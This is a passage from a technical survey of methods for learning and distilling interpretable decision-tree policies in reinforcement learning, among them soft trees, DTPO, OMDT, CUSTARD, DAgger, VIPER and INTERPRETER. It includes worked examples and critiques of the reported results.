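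Trying every tree is infeasible even for small problems. In the game of the tiger and the antelope, each of the four coordinates has four useful thresholds, so there are 16 possible tests. A complete tree of depth 3 has seven tests and eight leaves, and each leaf can hold any of five actions. There are therefore 16⁷ × 5⁸, or about 100 trillion, ways to fill in the tree, although many of them represent the same policy.

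### Soft trees and what conversion costs

Silva and colleagues get a usable gradient by softening the tests, which Suárez and Lutsko had already done for ordinary prediction in 1999. Each node computes

μ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−α(β·x − φ))),

where β·x is a weighted sum of the inputs, φ is a threshold and α sets how steep the change is around the threshold. The node gives a weight of μ to one branch and 1 − μ to the other, so the output is a mixture of all the leaves. Each leaf holds a probability for every action.

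In the grid world, take x as the only input, with β = 1, φ = 1 and α = 4. In the left column, where x = 0.5, μ is 0.12, so the agent moves right with 88% probability and down with 12%. A small change in φ now changes these probabilities by an amount proportional to αμ(1 − μ), which is 0.42 here. With α = 20 the test is almost hard, but the same quantity falls to 0.0009. Soft nodes are therefore easier to train than steep ones but harder to read.

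Silva and colleagues also examined which learning algorithm suits such trees. In Q-learning, the leaves would store action values. Policy-gradient methods change the action probabilities directly, making an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. On a chain of four states where the best threshold is 2.5, they set the leaves to suitable values and looked for thresholds at which learning would stop. Q-learning had five such thresholds, only one of them at 2.5, while the policy gradient had one, at about 2.47. This is one tiny example, but it led them to train their trees with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method that discourages large changes to the policy in one update.

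After training, the soft tree is converted into an ordinary one. Each node keeps only the input with the largest weight, and its new threshold is φ divided by that weight. Each leaf keeps only its most probable action.

Converting the clinic's oblique test to a test on one input can change its decisions. Suppose a soft node has learned to favour a blood test when 2x₁ + x₂ is above 5, where x₁ is temperature in degrees above normal and x₂ is days of illness. The conversion keeps only x₁ and sets its threshold to 5/2 = 2.5 degrees. The patient with x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 3 has a sum of 6, so the soft node favours the test, but the converted node sends the patient home. This happens because dividing 5 by the weight on x₁ treats x₂ as zero. If most patients have been ill for about three days, a threshold of 1 degree would preserve more of the original decisions.

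The table gives the average rewards of the best trees and rule lists before and after conversion, averaged over five runs on the first two tasks. A rule list is a tree in which one branch of every test leads straight to a leaf.

| Task | Soft tree | Converted tree | Soft rule list | Converted rule list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 499.5 | 500 | 414.4 |
| LunarLander | 97.9 | −88 | 84.5 | −78.4 |
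| Wildfire tracking | −32.0 | −36.4 | −32.3 | −39.8 |
| StarCraft II mini-game | 6.6 | 4.2 | 11.3 | 0.7 |

The loss is negligible for the CartPole tree but very large on LunarLander. Silva and colleagues call the converted trees competitive with the best neural network. This is true on CartPole and wildfire tracking, but on LunarLander the converted tree scored −88 and the network 87.7. They also report that the converted tree on LunarLander is a threefold improvement over a tree fitted to recorded decisions of their best model, which scored −280.9. A ratio of two negative scores means little, because it depends on where zero falls on the scale.

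The converted trees can still be informative. In the wildfire task, two drones try to stay close to two spreading fires, and the tree never sends a drone south or east. The simulated fires always spread from the southeast to the northwest, so a firefighter could recognise the rule as sensible. When Silva and colleagues later tested how well people could use their policies, they showed participants converted trees because soft trees are hard to follow.

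### Keeping the tests hard during training

If converting a soft tree to a hard one makes the policy worse, one remedy is to convert it before every decision instead of once at the end. Paleja, Niu and colleagues do this with Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCTs) in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Continuous Control*. When the agent acts, each node tests one input against one threshold and sends the state down one branch. Training updates use the gradient of the soft tree, as though the agent had acted with it, a substitution known as the straight-through trick. The gradient is approximate because it comes from a slightly different tree, but the rewards come from the tree that people will read.

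They also select the input whose weight has the largest absolute value. Silva and colleagues' published formula selects the largest signed weight, so it would choose an input with a weight of 1 over one with a weight of −5.

Paleja and colleagues tested ICCTs on six tasks with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. On the four driving tasks, the trees in the table all had 16 leaves with fixed outputs, so the comparison is fair. The scores are averages over five runs.

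| Driving task | Soft tree | Converted after training | Hard during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 464.7 | −43,526 | 374.2 |
| Single-lane ring | 120.9 | 68.1 | 120.5 |
| Multi-lane ring | 1,248.0 | 664.5 | 1,271.7 |
| Figure-8 | 1,033.2 | 322.9 | 1,003.8 |

On all four tasks, training with hard tests avoids most of the drop in score caused by converting a soft tree to a hard one, though on lane keeping the tree still scores about a fifth less than the soft tree. The LunarLander comparison is less even because the trees differ in size. Converting a soft tree with eight leaves reduced its score from 226.4 to −451.6, while the ICCT scored 192.4 with 32 leaves.

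An ICCT can have fewer leaves if each one contains a small linear model instead of a fixed output. On LunarLander, a tree with eight leaves that each use one input per action scored 190.1, about the same as the tree with 32 fixed leaves. Eight leaves that use every input scored 300.5, but that policy has 165 parameters, slightly more than the 157 of the 32-leaf tree, and a reader has to interpret 16 weighted sums. Vos and Verwer object that linear functions in the leaves make a tree harder to interpret. Testing whether such a tree is harder to interpret than one with four times as many fixed leaves would require an experiment with people.

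*Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) presents SYMPOL, which also trains hard trees with single-input tests but keeps a fixed action in each leaf. It combines PPO with GradTree, an earlier method for fitting such trees by gradient, and leaves the rest of the learning program as it would be for a neural network. PPO optimises the same tree that people read, so there is no conversion loss, though the tree can still score badly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* reports that SYMPOL earns significantly higher rewards than other methods for training tree policies on several tasks, especially LunarLander, where Silva and colleagues' trees lost so much, and a version of Pendulum with continuous actions. It adds that trees generally work best when the inputs are categories, because a single threshold can separate them cleanly.

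Hard trees seem to be more delicate to train than networks. Kohler, Akrour and Preux write that Marton and colleagues, who developed SYMPOL, often needed extra measures, such as changing the amount of data per update during training, to match the results of imitating a network.

### Refitting the whole tree

Decision Tree Policy Optimization (DTPO), the method that Vos and Verwer present in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, never needs a gradient through the tree. It starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability, and then repeats the following steps 1,500 times:

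1. The agent follows the current tree for 10,000 steps.
2. For each step, the program estimates the advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the agent's average behaviour in that state.
3. It calculates how the action probabilities in each recorded state should change to make good actions more likely.
4. It fits a new tree to these improved probabilities with an ordinary greedy algorithm, and keeps the new tree if it improves the training objective.

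Suppose the agent in CartPole currently pushes left or right with equal probability, and pushing left in some state has an advantage of 1. With a learning rate of 1, and considering that step alone, the target probability of pushing left in that state becomes 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. If the advantage were −1, the target would be about 27%.

The tests are hard throughout, but the leaves hold probabilities during training and must still be converted to single actions. Every ten rounds, the program makes a copy of the tree in which each leaf keeps only its most probable action, and evaluates it. At the end it returns the best of these copies. Rounding can still worsen performance, but this selection avoids choosing a tree that happens to do badly once rounded.

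DTPO's trees, limited to 16 leaves, averaged 493.75 out of 500 on CartPole, about the same as a neural network trained with PPO. They always caught the antelope in the tiger game and got the maximum score on a task based on exclusive or, the rule that a greedy algorithm can fail to learn in the stairwell example. A poor first split matters less when the tree has 16 leaves, because later splits can make up for it.

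DTPO did much worse on other tasks. On Pendulum, where the agent must swing up an arm and balance it, DTPO scored −628, compared with −149 for the PPO network. VIPER, which copies a network into a tree, reached −207 with the same number of leaves, so a better tree of that size exists, but DTPO did not find it. On the largest version of FrozenLake, a slippery maze with holes, DTPO reached the goal in 15% of attempts and the PPO network in 1%. This suggests that DTPO shares the weaknesses of other policy-gradient methods, which learn poorly when the agent rarely reaches a reward. DTPO's average score was higher than VIPER's on 7 of the 17 tasks, with only three runs per method.

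Refitting the tree can also make DTPO lose what it learned earlier. Unlike a neural network, which keeps what it has learned in its parameters, a new tree contains only what the latest batch of data supports. If the agent did not visit some region in its last 10,000 steps, the batch has no data to preserve the old tests there. Vos and Verwer list as limitations the need for large batches and the risk of settling on a policy that no small change improves.

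Vos and Verwer's experiments with different tree sizes suggest how small a good policy can be. CartPole needs about four leaves. The resulting tree pushes left when the pole is leaning and turning to the left, and right in the mirror-image case, and anybody can see why this balances the pole. But when the pole starts hanging down and the agent must swing it up, a near-optimal tree takes 64 leaves according to the paper's text and at least 128 according to a caption. They print a smaller tree for this task, trained with a limit of 32 leaves, and concede that even this may be too large to interpret completely. They still point out that it treats the left and right edges of the screen symmetrically, so reading part of a tree has some value.

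### Searching when the rules are known

If a computer has the full list of states, transition probabilities and rewards, it can search for the best tree without trial and error. Vos and Verwer did this earlier, in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), with a method called OMDT. They formulate the search as a mixed-integer linear program, which has a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. Standard solvers can handle such problems and prove that no better solution exists.

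The main variables are state-action frequencies, which count how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. In the grid world, the one-test tree takes the agent from the top left cell through the top right cell to the goal. With γ = 0.99, the frequencies are 1 for moving right in the top left cell, 0.99 for moving down in the top right cell and 98.01 for moving down in the goal. Multiplying each frequency by its reward and adding the results gives the total reward, which is again 98.01r.

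The constraints ensure that the frequencies are possible. For example, the frequency of leaving the top right cell must equal 0.99 times the frequency of moving into it, plus the probability of starting there. Other constraints limit each node to one test and set the frequency of an action to zero wherever the tree chooses a different one. The solver picks the tree and the frequencies together, so every candidate tree is paired with the states it would lead to. This solves the problem of shifting data, but the program needs variables for every state.

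According to Xiong and colleagues, OMDT was feasible for problems with roughly 1,000 to 10,000 states and trees up to about five to seven levels deep. In some larger problems, such as tic-tac-toe, it took hours to outperform VIPER. A standard LunarLander state includes continuous quantities such as height and speed, which would have to be rounded before anyone could list the states.

Xiong and colleagues developed SPOT to make the search faster. It starts with some tree and calculates how often the agent visits each state and what each state is worth. It then searches for a tree that maximises

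Σ Φ(s) × [R(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]],

where a is the action the new tree would choose in state s, while the visit frequencies Φ and the values V come from the old tree. Because those numbers stay fixed during the search, each state's contribution depends only on the tree, and the computer can evaluate the states separately and in parallel. It then recalculates the frequencies and values for the new tree and repeats the process.

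Fixing the frequencies makes SPOT faster, but the new tree may send the agent to states that the old one rarely visited, and these states then get too little weight. Xiong and colleagues prove that SPOT reaches the optimal policy if a tree of the permitted kind can represent one and the frequencies are all above zero. A small tree may not meet the first condition. SPOT returns the best tree from all the rounds, which protects against a bad last step, but the best possible small tree may not be among them.

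The comparison of SPOT with OMDT covered nine problems with 256 to 7,958 states, using trees of depth 3 and a one-hour limit. SPOT alone did better than OMDT on five problems and worse on four. When it started from a tree that OMDT had found in five minutes, it did better on five, tied on one and did worse on three. The largest reported improvement is 1,202%, on a communication protocol called FireWire, where OMDT's normalised return was 0.049 and SPOT's was 0.638. This is a real gain, but OMDT's return was so close to zero that almost any success would be a very large percentage improvement. The claim that the warm start "consistently outperforms" the alternatives is wrong, since in the tiger game it scored 0.653, compared with 0.813 for OMDT and 0.841 for SPOT alone.

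### Questions as actions

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin et al.) changes the task so that the agent builds a tree by acting. Before each ordinary action, the agent can test whether feature j is at most v, for a small penalty in reward. It observes only lower and upper bounds on each feature, not the state itself, and its tests tighten those bounds. After each ordinary action, the bounds return to their widest values.

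Kohler, Akrour and Preux trace one episode of this kind on the grid world. Each coordinate lies between 0 and 2, and ζ is the reward for asking a question, which is negative if questions are penalized. The table follows their trace and adds one step, with a reward of 1 for each action in the goal.

| Step | Cell | Known bounds on x | What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Top left | 0 to 2 | Asks whether x ≤ 1; yes | ζ |
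| 1 | Top left | 0 to 1 | Moves right | 0 |
| 2 | Top right | 0 to 2 | Asks whether x ≤ 1; no | ζ |
| 3 | Top right | 1 to 2 | Moves down | 0 |
| 4 | Goal | 0 to 2 | Asks whether x ≤ 1; no | ζ |
| 5 | Goal | 1 to 2 | Moves down | 1 |

The bounds on y stay at 0 to 2 because the agent never tests y. To get the tree, a program starts with the widest bounds and checks what the policy does. The policy tests whether x ≤ 1, so this test becomes the root. The program then follows both outcomes. The policy moves right when the bounds on x are 0 to 1 and down when they are 1 to 2, so these moves become the two leaves.

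The extraction works only if the policy depends on the bounds alone. An agent that could see its coordinates would have no reason to accept the penalty for asking questions, and its choices might not form a tree. But hiding the coordinates causes a problem for the usual learning rule, Q-learning, which judges an action partly by the value of what the agent observes next. After every ordinary action the agent observes the same thing, the widest bounds, so reaching the goal and hitting a wall look alike.

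Topin and colleagues get around this by adding a second value function that takes the whole state as input. They use it only to calculate training targets. The agent still chooses its actions from the bounds alone, so the extracted tree is exact.

Topin and colleagues tested this method, CUSTARD, with three learning algorithms and 50 trials per setting. On CartPole, with trees limited to a depth of two, it averaged between 198.7 and 200 out of 200. In PrereqWorld, where the agent must make items in the right order, its trees averaged a depth of about four, compared with almost six for VIPER, for nearly the same reward. In PotholeWorld, the agent drives in one of three lanes, two of which are faster but have potholes. When the tree was too shallow to describe where the potholes were, CUSTARD learned to stay in the slow lane, whereas VIPER imperfectly copied an expert's lane changes and hit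 potholes. Topin and colleagues designed PotholeWorld so that cutting down the best large tree would not give the best small one. The result shows that training directly from reward can have an advantage, but not how common that advantage is.

### Learning without seeing the state

In *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, Kohler and colleagues point out that Topin and colleagues' task is a partially observable Markov decision process, a well-studied type of problem in which the agent receives an observation instead of the state. Extracting a tree requires a deterministic, memoryless policy, which always responds to the same observation with the same action. Finding the best such policy is NP-hard in general, even when the rules of the task are known.

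The grid world shows why learning can go wrong. Assume ζ is 0.5, each action in the goal earns 1, and γ is 0.99 for every step, including questions. The table compares the one-test tree with a tree with no test that always moves down.

| Starting cell | Value of always moving down | Value of the one-test tree |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 100 | 74.9 |
| Top right | 99 | 73.9 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 73.9 |
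| Top left | 0 | 72.9 |
| Average | 49.8 | 73.9 |

On average the one-test tree is much better, but it is worse in the goal and the top right cell, because the agent spends half its time on tests it does not need there. Before it has tested anything, the agent cannot tell which of the four cells it is in, so it must use one policy for all of them. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some policy is best in every state at once, and Q-learning relies on this, but here no tree is best in every cell. The agent also never leaves the goal, so once there it gathers more and more evidence that moving immediately gives more reward than testing first.

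Kohler and colleagues trained several learning algorithms on this task, running each one 100 times for each of 100 values of ζ between 0 and 1. The one-test tree is optimal across essentially this whole range, but the algorithms most often learned the tree with no test. With ζ below 0 or above 1, they consistently found the best policy, which is trivial in those cases, either never asking or only asking.

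They then fixed ζ at 0.5 and tried a wide range of settings for each algorithm, with ten runs of a million steps per setting. Q-learning found the one-test tree in about 3% of runs. When it was given the coordinates and only had to learn an ordinary policy, it succeeded in about 50% of runs, and it did equally well when the actions for asking questions were added. Hiding the state is therefore the obvious remaining cause of the difficulty, since the extra actions didn't lower the success rate.

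The 50% rate is an average over many settings, some of them presumably bad, which would explain why it is so low for a problem with four states. With one ordinary setting, Q-learning consistently found an optimal policy over 100 runs. The 3% must also include bad settings, so the gap between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone. The 3% is for ordinary Q-learning applied to the bounds. Algorithms with a second value function that takes the whole state as input, as in Topin and colleagues' method, found the one-test tree more often, but Kohler and colleagues consider the approach much too difficult and resource-intensive for such a simple problem.

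They also replaced the grid world with a task in which the agent labels four data points and the next point is random whatever it does. The learning algorithms then consistently found the best tree. In this task the agent can learn everything it needs from a question, so the experiment removes both hidden information and the effects of actions on later states. It cannot separate the two problems on its own, but together with the runs in which the agent could see its coordinates, it makes a good case that they are harmful in combination.

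### How far a four-state test carries

A method that usually misses a one-test tree in a world of four cells is unlikely to find larger trees. But the experiment is harder on Topin and colleagues' method than their own design would be. They use a separate discount factor for questions, close to 1, so that asking brings a penalty but hardly delays later rewards. Kohler and colleagues' definition has no separate factor, so each question delays all later rewards, and the one-test tree is worthwhile only if the agent gets a positive reward for asking.

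With a discount factor of 1 for questions and a penalty of 0.01 for each, the one-test tree would have an average value of about 98, compared with 49.8 for always moving down. It would also nearly match moving down in the two cells where it is now much worse. The difficulty might be considerably smaller, but it would remain because the agent would still not know where it was before asking. Kohler and colleagues don't report this variant for the grid world.

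Kohler and colleagues tried to reproduce Topin and colleagues' results on CartPole and found that imitation did better than learning with questions, whereas Topin and colleagues had found the two about equal. This is useful evidence from a larger task, but it is not a clean replication, because Topin and colleagues had not explained how they limited the depth of their trees, and Kohler's group had to try several ways of doing it.

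The result also applies only to agents that choose their own tests. In DTPO and SYMPOL, a program adjusts the tree from outside, so the agent does not have to learn values for tests as separate actions. These methods can get stuck too, as DTPO did on Pendulum, but the four-cell experiment does not show that they will. NP-hardness does not rule out success on particular problems either. Finding the best ordinary classification tree is also NP-hard, and computers now do it routinely at small depths.

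Kohler and colleagues recommend that researchers concentrate on imitation or on parametric trees, whose shape the designer fixes in advance while a program learns the tests and actions. They count DTPO in the second group, although it chooses a new shape in every round and fixes only the maximum size. They acknowledge that a designer who picks too small a shape may exclude every good policy, and one who picks too large a shape may have to prune the tree afterwards. They also correct Vos and Verwer's claim that Topin and colleagues' approach requires a complete specification of the task, a misunderstanding that may have kept others from testing it. The agent can learn by trial and error as long as every feature has known bounds.

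## Copying a neural policy into a tree

Neural networks are usually easier to train from reward than trees are, so many researchers train a network first and then fit a tree to its decisions. This is called distillation, with the network as the teacher and the tree as the student. Fitting the tree is ordinary supervised learning. Each training example is a state labelled with the teacher's action, so a standard algorithm such as CART can grow the tree. Bastani and colleagues justify the approach by citing Ba and Caruana, whose work suggested that deep networks outperform simpler models because they are easier to train, not because they can represent more. If so, a good tree may exist even when learning from reward fails to find it.

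### Why the tree has to act

The obvious way to copy a teacher is behavioral cloning, which means recording the teacher acting and fitting a tree to the recorded states and actions. A competent teacher only visits the states that competent play leads to, so the recordings contain no examples from other states. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a simple controller to copy a planning program in the video game Super Mario Bros. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, but the controller often ended up right against one, where it had no example to follow, and got stuck. Recording more of the planner's games did not help, because the planner never got stuck.

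A small error rate can therefore lead to many mistakes. Suppose a student makes a mistake with probability ε in each state the teacher would visit, and its first mistake takes it into unfamiliar states where it makes a mistake at every remaining step. The chance that it has made a mistake by step t is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ. Adding this up over T steps gives roughly T²ε/2 expected mistakes when Tε is small. With ε = 0.001 and 200 steps, that is about 19 mistakes, compared with 0.2 if each mistake had no effect on later steps. The worst-case bound that Ross and Bagnell proved earlier is T²ε, or 40 here.

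The usual remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced in the same paper. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as behavioral cloning with an added loop in which the student acts and the teacher corrects it. For a tree, it works as follows:

1. The teacher acts, and the program records each state and the teacher's action in it.
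2. The program fits a tree to these records.
3. The tree acts, and the program records the states that the tree reaches.
4. The teacher labels each of these states with the action it would have taken there.
5. The program adds the new records to the old ones, fits a new tree to all of them and returns to step 3.

After a set number of rounds, the program keeps the tree that does best in a final check. By then the data include states that the trees reached through their own mistakes, along with the actions the teacher would take to recover.

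Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. The teacher was a human driver, and the student was a linear model that steered using the colours in a small image. With behavioral cloning, the student did not improve as the driver recorded more laps, because the laps were all much alike. With DAgger, the student almost never fell off after five rounds, and after 15 it never did. DAgger suits distillation because a neural teacher can label thousands of states in seconds, a task that is tedious for a human driver.

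DAgger guarantees that the student's total reward falls short of the teacher's by at most about uTε, where ε is now an error rate on states that the students themselves reached. The factor u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If the teacher can recover from most mistakes, u is small and the shortfall grows in proportion to T instead of T². But the proof requires a convex (bowl-shaped) loss function, and the loss function for trees is not convex. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the procedure as a heuristic when the student is a tree.

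### Weighting the states that matter

In some tasks one wrong action loses all the reward that would have followed, as when the pole falls in CartPole. Then u is as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for behavioral cloning. DAgger also gives every disagreement with the teacher the same weight, so a small tree may use its few tests on states where the choice of action hardly matters.

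Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER to avoid this. It follows DAgger's loop, but gives each state a weight equal to the gap between the teacher's best and worst action values:

w(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a).

Before growing each tree, the program draws a new sample from the records, with probabilities proportional to these weights. CART itself needs no changes.

Suppose the data for CartPole contain 1,000 records of two kinds, with the invented action values in the table.

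| State | Value of pushing left | Value of pushing right | Weight | Records | Share after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole nearly upright | 90 | 89 | 1 | 900 | 10% |
| Pole about to fall to the right | 0 | 80 | 80 | 100 | 90% |

A tree with only one leaf for both kinds of state must take the same action in both. DAgger trains it to push left, which matches the teacher in 900 records but loses 80 points in each of the other 100, a total of 8,000. After VIPER's resampling, most of the records come from the second kind of state, so the leaf pushes right. That tree differs from the teacher in 900 records but loses only 900 points.

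With two actions, the weight is exactly the reward lost by a mistake. With three or more, it is the reward lost by the worst possible mistake, which may not be the one the tree makes. This limits an example Bastani and colleagues use to argue for measuring lost reward. In a 19-cell version, the agent starts in the middle of a corridor. An opening in the floor of the second cell from the left leads to a reward of 30, the right-hand end gives 29.5, and the left-hand end gives nothing. The teacher walks left, then down through the opening.

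Suppose the student can only go left everywhere or right everywhere. Going left matches the teacher in every cell on the way except the one with the opening, but earns nothing. Going right contradicts the teacher in every cell before the last, but earns 29.5. Bastani and colleagues prove that minimising disagreements with the teacher selects the worse policy here, whereas minimising lost reward selects the better one.

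But VIPER's weights would not fix this. Trying to go down where there is no opening ends the task with no reward, so the worst action loses 30 in reward in every cell between the two ends. All those cells get the same weight, and the program would still go left. The proof concerns the reward actually lost, and VIPER's weight is only an upper bound on that loss.

When a teacher provides action probabilities instead of values, VIPER uses the logarithms of those probabilities. If the teacher picks one of two actions with 99% probability, the weight is ln(99/1), or about 4.6. At 60% probability, the weight is about 0.4. These weights measure how strongly the teacher prefers an action, so they are a good substitute for values only if the teacher's preferences are strong where the choice of action greatly affects the reward.

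### What VIPER achieved

Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with plain DAgger on a version of Atari Pong with seven numerical inputs, using maximum tree depths from 4 to 16. The table gives the smallest tree that reached each score, where 21 is perfect and 0 means the two players score equally.

| Score in Pong | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
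| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Raising VIPER's score from 20 to 21 takes six times as many nodes. Even the tree that scores 20 is hard to read as a whole, since it has 64 leaves, four times Vos and Verwer's limit. On CartPole, a tree with a single test earned the maximum score of 200, whereas fitted Q-iteration with a tree policy reached only 104.3 after 200,000 practice episodes.

The largest tree they report controls HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. It copies its teacher closely, scoring 4,014 to the teacher's 4,189, but it has 9,757 nodes, too many for anyone to read in full. According to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, VIPER's trees are much smaller than DAgger's but still do not offer the best available trade-off between size and reward.

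### Trees as programs that people can edit

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues designed INTERPRETER, the method in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, to produce smaller trees that people can read and change. It also runs DAgger's loop, for ten rounds of 10,000 steps each, but changes the tree's inputs and output format.

For Atari games, the tree receives the coordinates of objects such as the ball and the paddles instead of pixels. A tool called OCAtari reads the coordinates from the game's memory. INTERPRETER adds the difference between every pair of inputs as a new input, so CART can test in one step whether the player is above the ball. This allows a limited kind of oblique tree, in which each test involves at most two features, with weights 1 and −1.

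Seaquest, a submarine game, has 172 inputs and therefore 14,706 pairs. INTERPRETER removes inputs that never change, which leaves 54 inputs and 1,431 pairs. Without this step, INTERPRETER ran out of memory on some games. Finally, it turns the best tree into a Python program of nested if-else statements and merges branches that lead to the same action.

Trees with as few as 16 nodes, or about eight leaves, outperformed their teachers on standard control tasks and on the Atari games Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders. With 64 nodes, the trees matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues call the scores on the other two games comparable but also write that no tree of this size matched the teacher on Tennis. On simulated robots, the trees matched their teachers for HalfCheetah and Swimmer but failed to control Walker2d and Hopper, which must balance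 as they move.

Without difference tests, trees of the same sizes never came close to the teachers in the Atari games. VIPER got a perfect score in Pong with ordinary tests, but its tree had 769 nodes.

Even if a fitted 64-node tree fails to match its teacher, another tree of that size might succeed. For Tennis, the researchers fitted one 32-node tree for when the player is above the net and another for when the player is below it, then joined them with a single test. The combined tree did better than one 64-node tree fitted in the usual way. CART had evidently failed to find a useful first test that a person who knew the game could supply.

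Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues write that the difference tests do not harm interpretability, because a difference represents something like a distance along one axis. This is true of "player height minus ball height", but the program they print for Seaquest also subtracts a submarine's vertical position from the player's horizontal position. A reader could easily compute this difference but could not say what it means. Allowing only differences between coordinates on the same axis would rule out such tests, though it might lower the reward.

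### Does the weighting help?

The INTERPRETER paper also tested VIPER's weighting. In Atari Pong, weighted and unweighted trees with the same number of nodes performed about equally well, which the paper says contradicts Bastani and colleagues. It suggests that the teacher's action values may have been poor, that difference tests may make weighting unnecessary, or that the effect may depend on limiting the number of leaves instead of the depth.

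The last explanation is plausible because, with a depth limit, CART keeps splitting every branch until it reaches the limit, including branches that hardly affect play. With a leaf limit, it makes the most useful splits first. Some of DAgger's 7,967 nodes may therefore have come from the way Bastani and colleagues limited the trees.

The experiment was not a close replication, however. Bastani and colleagues' teacher in Pong had learned action values, but INTERPRETER's had only action probabilities, so its developers used the logarithms of those probabilities. They also state the weight differently, as the average action value minus the lowest. If the average counts all actions equally, this halves every weight when there are two actions, which makes no difference, but it can change the relative weights when there are three. For example, a state with action values of 10, 10 and 0 gets twice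 the weight of one with 10, 0 and 0, although VIPER's formula weights them equally. The results show that weighting is not always necessary, but they do not refute the original finding.

### Correcting a policy by editing it

In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their heights are 99.9% correlated. A policy can therefore play well by using the opponent's position instead of the ball's, and many policies fail when the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. INTERPRETER's Pong program had this defect, since one of its six conditions used the opponent's height to choose between moving up and down.

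The researchers replaced the opponent's height with the ball's height in that condition. Without any retraining, the edited program scored as well as before in the ordinary game and no longer did worse against the motionless opponent. Earlier researchers had fixed the same problem by hiding the opponent and training a new network.

This is good evidence that a readable tree is useful in practice, because the edit depended on finding the faulty test. Another edit, to the tree for Seaquest, is weaker evidence. The game rewards the agent for shooting enemies but not for rescuing divers, which is the goal in the instruction manual. Adding a first line that sends the submarine up whenever it has a diver raised the share of cases in which it saved at least one from 18.6% to 98.5%. But a programmer could put the same line in front of a neural network without reading the network.

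### Cutting a copied tree down

A tree grown to copy a teacher tends to use all the leaves it is allowed. Ringer and Tokic allowed up to 1,024 leaves and found that the CartPole tree grew far larger than the task required. The table compares some of these trees, before pruning, with their teachers.

| Task | Reward of tree | Reward of teacher |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 488 | 500 |
| MountainCar | −102 | −101 |
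| LunarLander | 233 | 149 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Walker2d | 1,815 | 3,917 |

The copy nearly matches the teacher on the first two tasks and does better on LunarLander. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the LunarLander teacher had overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better, but they did not test this.

The HalfCheetah result is harder to explain. The tree earned only 56% of its teacher's reward, although Ringer and Tokic say they used INTERPRETER's distillation method, which had matched a HalfCheetah teacher using a tree with far fewer leaves. They mention only data from the teacher's own play and don't mention difference tests. If they omitted the later rounds of data collection and the difference tests, that might explain the gap.

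They then pruned the trees. The simplest step merges two neighbouring leaves with the same action, which never changes a decision. They also tried cutting every branch at a fixed depth, and turning a node into a leaf when nearly all its training cases have the same action. Their own method, Decision-tree Adaptive Constrained Pruning (DACP), did better than both on most tasks. It relies on how often the policy uses each node:

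1. The program runs the policy and counts the visits to each node.
2. It removes a batch of the least visited nodes and runs the smaller tree to measure its reward.
3. If the reward is high enough, it keeps the smaller tree. If not, it splits the batch in half and tries each half separately, until it has isolated the nodes that the policy needs.
4. It merges matching leaves, counts the visits again and continues. When no candidates remain, it retries the nodes it could not remove before, and stops if none can go.

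Measuring the reward is necessary because a rarely visited node can be vital. For example, the test that catches a falling pole may apply in only one state out of a hundred. VIPER's weights address the same problem.

The minimum reward at each step is

min(max(R_last − Δ, Φ), Γ),

where R_last is the previous tree's reward, Δ is the largest drop allowed in one step, Φ is an absolute floor and Γ is the original reward minus Δ. For example, suppose the CartPole tree starts at 488 and the designer allows drops of 5% per step and 20% overall. Then Δ is 24.4, Φ is 390.4 and Γ is 463.6. After a tree that scores 450, the next must score at least 425.6. After one that scores 400, it must score at least 390.4. If pruning has raised the reward to 500, a tree that scores 463.6 is still acceptable.

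The pseudocode in Ringer and Tokic's appendix gives a different rule, which takes the lower of R_last − Δ and Φ. After a tree that scored 390, that rule would accept one that scored 366, then one that scored 341, and so on, so the floor would no longer stop the policy from getting worse. Anyone reusing the method should follow the formula instead of the pseudocode.

On CartPole, DACP reduced the tree to six leaves without losing performance, so at least 99% of the leaves in a full 1,024-leaf tree would have been unnecessary. On LunarLander with continuous actions, the reward fell from about 237 with 1,024 leaves to 138 with 116, then rose to 206 with 32. Ringer and Tokic report margins of 91 to 164 points for these scores. A designer who picks the best small tree from such a long series may be picking a lucky one, and should test it again on new episodes.

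### The best copy and the best tree

The main objection to distillation is that it trains the tree to agree with the teacher, but the designer wants a tree that earns reward. Kohler and colleagues show in an appendix to *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* that these aims can conflict even in the four-cell grid world.

In the goal, all four moves are equally good, so an optimal teacher may choose any of them. Suppose the teacher moves right in the left column, down in the top right cell and left in the goal. These are three different actions, but a tree with one test has only two leaves. If the test is x ≤ 1, the second leaf covers both the top right cell and the goal, so it must use the same action in both.

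Over 100 steps starting from the top left cell, the teacher spends one step in that cell, one in the top right cell and 98 in the goal. The table compares two trees, each with a single test, on these 100 states.

| Tree | Agreement with the teacher | Result from the top left cell |
|---|---|---|
| Right if x ≤ 1, otherwise left | 99 of 100 | Moves back and forth along the top row forever |
| Right if x ≤ 1, otherwise down | 2 of 100 | Reaches the goal in two moves |

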